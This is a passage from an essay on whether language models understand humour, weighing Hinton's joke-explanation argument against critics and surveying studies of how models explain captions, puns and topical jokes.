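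Downes replies that people make mistakes all the time and that his cat understands plenty without reasoning very well. Marcus answers that people forget where they put their keys but don't sincerely claim that someone else owns a chicken that doesn't exist, so the models' errors must come from a different mechanism. He may be right, but these are errors of 2023 models, and a model that gets a family tree wrong could still have understood a pun, just as a person who misses one joke may have understood others.

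Hinton and Marcus may disagree less than they seem to. Marcus allows that one might attribute "some shallow level of understanding" to language models. He denies that they have deep understanding, which for him includes common sense and the ability to reason about causes. Hinton's argument requires only enough understanding to explain the joke.

### Telling jokes, enjoying them and being conscious

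Explaining a joke is different from telling one, and Hinton conceded in 2023 that the models were terrible at telling them. University College Dublin's *Clown Computing 101* credits ChatGPT with explaining humorous comparisons well but cites an analysis that found it "fun but not funny", partly because it had seen the same 25 jokes too often. In one of ChatGPT's own jokes, reprinted by Popular Science, a man puts his money in the blender because he wants to make time fly. The joke seems to combine "time is money" with "time flies", but the blender has no connection to either saying.

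This counts against Hinton less than it seems to, because many critics can say exactly why a comic scene works but couldn't write one. It is still a little awkward for him, since a person who knew why jokes work would probably notice that this joke doesn't work.

Explaining a joke also doesn't require finding it funny. An anthropologist can explain a joke from another culture that doesn't amuse her, and a small child can laugh at a joke without being able to say why. University of Bern's *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?* separates recognising that something is funny from explaining why it is, and notes that the first depends on the situation and on who is joking with whom. If getting a joke means enjoying it, the Slashdot readers were right that PaLM's explanations don't show that it got the jokes. But we also say that people who groan at a pun get it, which suggests that getting a joke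 doesn't require enjoying it.

Hinton's joke argument doesn't require language models to be conscious, and he has kept saying that they understand while changing his view of their consciousness. On the Amanpour programme he said that bringing in sentience "just clouds the issue". Later in 2023 he told *60 Minutes* that the models understand but probably aren't conscious, because they don't have much self-awareness. Marcus called this a contradiction, because Hinton had just said that they have experiences in the same sense as people do. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) reports that by June 2025 he put language models "quite close" to humans in consciousness. Nick Frosst, his former protégé and a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, put them somewhere between a rock and a tree. In 2026 Hinton said that they were already conscious.

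Part of Hinton's case for machine consciousness rests on a thought experiment, which Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton* quotes. A chatbot with a camera and a robot arm points at an object. Someone puts a prism in front of the camera, and the chatbot points to the wrong place. When it learns about the prism, it says that it had the "subjective experience" of the object being off to one side. Hinton thinks the chatbot would be using those words just as we do. The newsletter responds with the example of a bicycle that displays a message apologising for being in the wrong gear for a hill. The message describes a change in the bicycle's state, but nobody would take it as evidence that the bicycle experienced that change.

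The science fiction writer Ted Chiang rejected machine consciousness outright in *The Atlantic* in June 2026. Big Technology reported that he compared believing in it to taking a convincing deepfake for real footage. In another passage, which Language Log quotes, he says that being open to the idea of a conscious language model is like being open to the idea that conscious beings lie dormant in a Microsoft Word document containing a conversation and wake whenever someone opens the file. This comparison seems to overlook that a language model works out what comes next in a conversation, while Word only displays it. 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* objects more generally that a deflating description of how a machine calculates can't show that it has no experience, because one could describe a brain in the same way.

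## What tests of joke explanation have found

Neither Google nor Hinton gave a failure rate for PaLM's joke explanations. Hinton was still relying on the test in June 2025, when he said on a podcast that "if it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand". Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) quote that remark and partly agree with it in *Who's Laughing Now?*, a survey of research on computers and humour. They argue that a model that only has to label a text as a joke can succeed by luck, but is very unlikely to produce a coherent explanation by accident. Researchers have since counted successes and failures, and their results suggest that models often grasp the joke but also explain jokes that aren't there.

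### Two early tests

In 2022, Hessel and colleagues published a test based on *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers write captions for a cartoon. A model had to pick out the caption written for a given cartoon from five finalists, choose the better of two captions for the same cartoon, and explain why a good caption was funny. They later added GPT-4, which worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, with five worked examples in the prompt. It matched captions correctly 84.5% of the time, compared with 94% for three people who looked at the cartoons themselves. It chose the caption the crowd preferred 73% of the time, compared with 84% for the people.

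Paid judges compared unlabeled explanations by GPT-4 and a human, and preferred the human's in 68% of pairs. In 39 of the 130 cases, all three judges chose the human's explanation, usually because GPT-4 had misinterpreted the scene. In one cartoon, two cavemen in a hole watch another who has a cave, and the caption mentions being "not a big fan of modern architecture". GPT-4 identified the hole as the modern architecture, but the joke refers to the cave. This looks like partial understanding, because GPT-4 apparently recognized that something primitive was standing in for a modern building but chose the wrong thing.

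The human explanations in this comparison were unusually strong. One of the researchers wrote most of them, skipping captions they didn't understand, after several attempts to get satisfactory explanations from crowdworkers had failed. So GPT-4 lost to a specialist who already understood the jokes, and it might have done better against an ordinary reader.

In early 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a joke for their paper *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023). Over 90% of the 1,008 jokes it produced were the same 25, all of which were already on the web. One of ChatGPT's jokes, about putting money in the blender to make time fly, combines two others. In one, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash, and in the other he puts his watch in the blender.

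ChatGPT explained valid jokes accurately, but it also invented explanations for invalid ones, which had the form of a joke but no punchline. Its success with the valid jokes is weak evidence of understanding, because they were all so familiar. The invented explanations are a bigger problem for Hinton's claim, since a system that will explain anything will also explain real jokes, whether or not it understands them. But the prompt, "Can you explain why this joke is funny", implied that there was a joke to explain, and a polite person might also make up an explanation in response.

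### Puns that no longer work

Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, tested seven models for this weakness, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They took 200 puns, half relying on two meanings of one word and half on two words that sound alike, and broke each pun by replacing its key word in four ways.

One of the originals was "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon." The reader hears "drag on", which is what long tales do, and fairy tales also have dragons in them. Here is what each replacement does to it:

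| Replacement | New ending | What is left of the pun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym of the written word | "wyvern" | A monster, but no sound of "drag on" |
| Synonym of the hidden word | "prolong" | Roughly the sense of "drag on", but no monster |
| Similar sound | "brag gone" | Some of the sound, but neither meaning |
| Random word | "tick" | Nothing |

The pun needs both meanings, so none of the four versions is a pun, but the models often classified them as puns. GPT-4o, the best of the seven overall, correctly rejected 59% of the sentences in the "prolong" category and only 33% in the "brag gone" category, where random guessing would have scored 50%. The models did reject more than 80% of randomly generated ordinary sentences, so they weren't calling everything a pun.

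The models also did much better on puns that worked. Zangari and Marcuzzo gathered 128 new puns, including some they wrote themselves, so that the models could not rely on a familiar collection. GPT-4o correctly named an average of about 1.5 of the two words that each of these puns depends on, with missed puns counted as zero.

Models mistake some sentences for puns because the phrasing is familiar. Many English puns follow set patterns, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." Zangari and Marcuzzo assembled 1,200 sentences that used six such patterns. Half of the sentences contained no pun, such as "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic." When GPT-4o called one of the 1,200 sentences a pun, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 98% on an older collection.

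The models' stated reasons are the most revealing part of the study. A model that found a pun had to name the two words involved and give a sense for each. Five native English speakers then examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models, and some answers contained more than one error:

| Error in the stated reason | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sentence does not support a claimed meaning | 66 | 49 | 50 |
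| The two words are not alike enough in sound or spelling | 50 | 39 | 27 |
| A word does not have the meaning given | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| The two meanings are too similar | 2 | 3 | 2 |

So the models generally got the meanings of the words right, but not whether the sentence used both meanings, which an explanation of a pun should show. This weakens Hinton's test more than GPT-4's losses to a human writer do, because a false explanation can have the same form as a true one, and someone who saw only the true ones would not suspect that the models also produced false ones.

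This doesn't mean the models understood nothing. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that a model may be "fixing" the pun as it reads. Turning "brag gone" back into "drag on" requires identifying the joke the sentence was setting up, much as people read past a misprint because they know what the writer meant. But this doesn't easily explain why a model would justify a pun by pairing two words that sound nothing alike.

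The answer format may have worsened the results. In the standard version, the model answered "yes" or "no" before giving the words and senses, so it was then justifying a verdict it had already given. But letting models reason first brought no significant gain on two of the ordinary pun collections, so the format is probably not the only problem.

The main results include no score for people on the broken puns. Most readers would presumably reject "tick". But a reader who knows the original might take "wyvern" as a joke about the joke, and Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that their data may contain accidental puns. People would therefore score high, but probably not 100%.

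### Jokes that need outside knowledge

Puns are a narrow sample of humour. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), Loakman, Thorne and Lin collected 600 jokes, 150 each of four types: puns on one word with two meanings, puns on words that sound alike, popular Reddit jokes that need only common sense, and topical Reddit jokes about particular people or events. Eight models (a larger and a smaller version each of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1) explained every joke in about 100 words, producing 4,800 explanations.

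One of the researchers scored every explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy (whether its statements were right) and for completeness (whether it covered what mattered). An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both. Two outside raters rescored 320 of the explanations, and their judgments of which were good matched the researcher's about 80% of the time.

No model reliably explained all four types. The study's regression implies that, compared with puns on sound, the odds of a good explanation were about 80% higher for puns on one word and roughly 40% lower for Reddit jokes. By this measure, topical jokes were only slightly harder to explain than other Reddit jokes, although the researchers rank them as clearly the hardest. Model size mattered more than the type of joke, with the larger models having over five times the smaller ones' odds of giving a good explanation. The models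 left out relevant points more often than they made false ones.

In one topical joke, the detergent brand Tide pays for a Super Bowl advertisement with its earnings from the teenage snack market. The joke refers to a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. The full-size versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all identified the craze, but GPT-4o Mini's explanation was that teenagers are messy eaters, which raises detergent sales. That is wrong but a sensible guess for someone who has never heard of the craze, and many adults would do no better. The mistake shows missing knowledge more than an inability to follow a joke. The study did not measure how well people explain the same jokes unaided.

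Puns on sound raise a different problem, because models learn mostly from written text. In their survey, Loakman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ashwin Baluja gave Gemini 1.5 both the text of the jokes and audio of them read aloud. Its explanations improved by only about 2.5% to 4%, so either the lack of sound is a small part of the difficulty or the model used the audio poorly.

### Explaining a concept and applying it

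*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use concepts that they explain correctly. It covers not jokes but 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, write new examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

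After defining a concept correctly, the models got about 40% of the writing and editing tasks wrong. They misclassified about 28% of the examples, which the researchers published as a 55% failure rate because they doubled the raw figure so that pure guessing would score 100%. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

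Mancoridis and colleagues use this to question using tests designed for people on models. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. If models can misunderstand in ways no person does, they can pass the exam without having the concept. This makes Mitchell and Krakauer's worry about judging machines by human standards measurable.

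The argument depends on the assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Many teachers would disagree, having met students who can recite the definition of an equilibrium but can't find one. Defining a concept is also only loosely comparable to explaining a joke. A definition of a sonnet appears in thousands of places on the web, but PaLM had to figure out how "pod" worked in a joke that nobody had told before, which is closer to applying a concept than to defining one. The broken puns are a better parallel because they test whether a model that can explain a pun can also tell when there isn't one. In both studies the models mostly seem to have a patchy understanding, since they would have done worse on the intact puns and the classification task if they had understood nothing.

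Language models can sometimes apply knowledge of humour. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024), which used satirical headlines as one of its two kinds of material, reports that models were poor at writing jokes but could beat crowdworkers at editing the humour out of a text. To do this, a model has to replace the funny part. But the researchers suspect that models succeed because they tend to choose likely wording, and a joke's twist is unlikely wording, so this skill may need less understanding than it seems to.

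### Judging which caption is funnier

A person can understand why a joke is meant to be funny without knowing whether other people will laugh. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same in language models. A humour expert judged that more than 85% of the explanations by o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, captured what was funny about a *New Yorker* caption. Yet when GPT-4o was given those explanations and had to choose between a caption that voters ranked in the top ten and one ranked around 1,000th, it picked the higher-ranked caption only 67% of the time.

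Telling the model to judge like a particular kind of person, such as a lawyer or a literature student, barely helped, but further training on voters' choices raised its score. After Zhou and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons, it scored 82% on 100 other cartoons. The tuned model still reached 79% without the explanations. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the voters' taste, and it seems unlikely that 279 cartoons taught GPT-4o much about how jokes work.

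Five experts on the contest, including cartoonists and editors, averaged 78% on a smaller set of similar pairs. Bob Mankoff, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor who created the contest, scored highest, at 85%. When the captions were closer in rank (around 30th against around 300th), the experts averaged 62% and the tuned model scored 63%. If experts are not far above chance, a model's failure at this task is weak evidence that it doesn't understand the jokes.

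### Newer models

Companies have since replaced nearly all the models in these studies. In *I See What You Did There*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested some newer ones, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on puns that combine a picture with a caption. In one, two pears hold hands above the words "We make a great pear." To make a version without the pun, they swapped the pears for apples in both the picture and the caption, which removes the play on "pair". The set has 445 puns and 890 non-puns.

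They asked each model either for a plain verdict or for a verdict with an explanation that named the words and meanings involved. These are the results for puns on sound:

| Model | Non-puns rejected, verdict only | Non-puns rejected, with explanation | Real puns accepted, with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 91% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 79% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27% | 69% | 97% |
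| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 35% | 97% |

Models still tend to accept false puns when they give only a verdict. They do much better when they have to explain their answer, which gives some support to Hinton's choice of explanation as the test. GPT-5.1 was cautious and missed a fifth of the real puns as a result, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still accepted about two thirds of the false ones. Some models made errors that were strange by human standards, such as claiming that "banana" sounds like "soul". Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o, from 2024, rejected more non-puns than two newer models from other companies.

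Xu and colleagues also report that GPT-5.1's explanations lost to the reference explanations about 90% of the time. This is weak evidence of how GPT-5.1 compares with people, because GPT-4o drafted the references from instructions that included the intended pun, and another language model judged the comparisons.

Large models have become better at finding the unstated word in a pun on sound, but they still make mistakes. Su, Huang and colleagues tested this on intact written puns in *PunGraph* (2026). On an older collection, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o both scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that penalises wrong and missing answers, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B scored 37. When the researchers gave the small model a list of similar-sounding words to choose from, its score rose to 59. This suggests it had trouble with sound as well as meaning, but it got the list only for puns it had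 already got wrong, so part of the gain may come from having a second try.

Accepting broken puns is the only failure that these studies come close to showing a model has overcome, and they do so only for GPT-5.1 when it has to explain its answers. None of them tests the leading models of late 2026. Su and colleagues used GPT-5.5 only to help sort their puns into types. The studies also leave open whether newer models still struggle with topical jokes, and whether judges would still prefer a human's explanation of a *New Yorker* caption. The main results of the two studies of broken puns don't include a human score, so it is not yet known whether GPT-5.1's 91% falls short of what a careful reader would achieve, or by how much.
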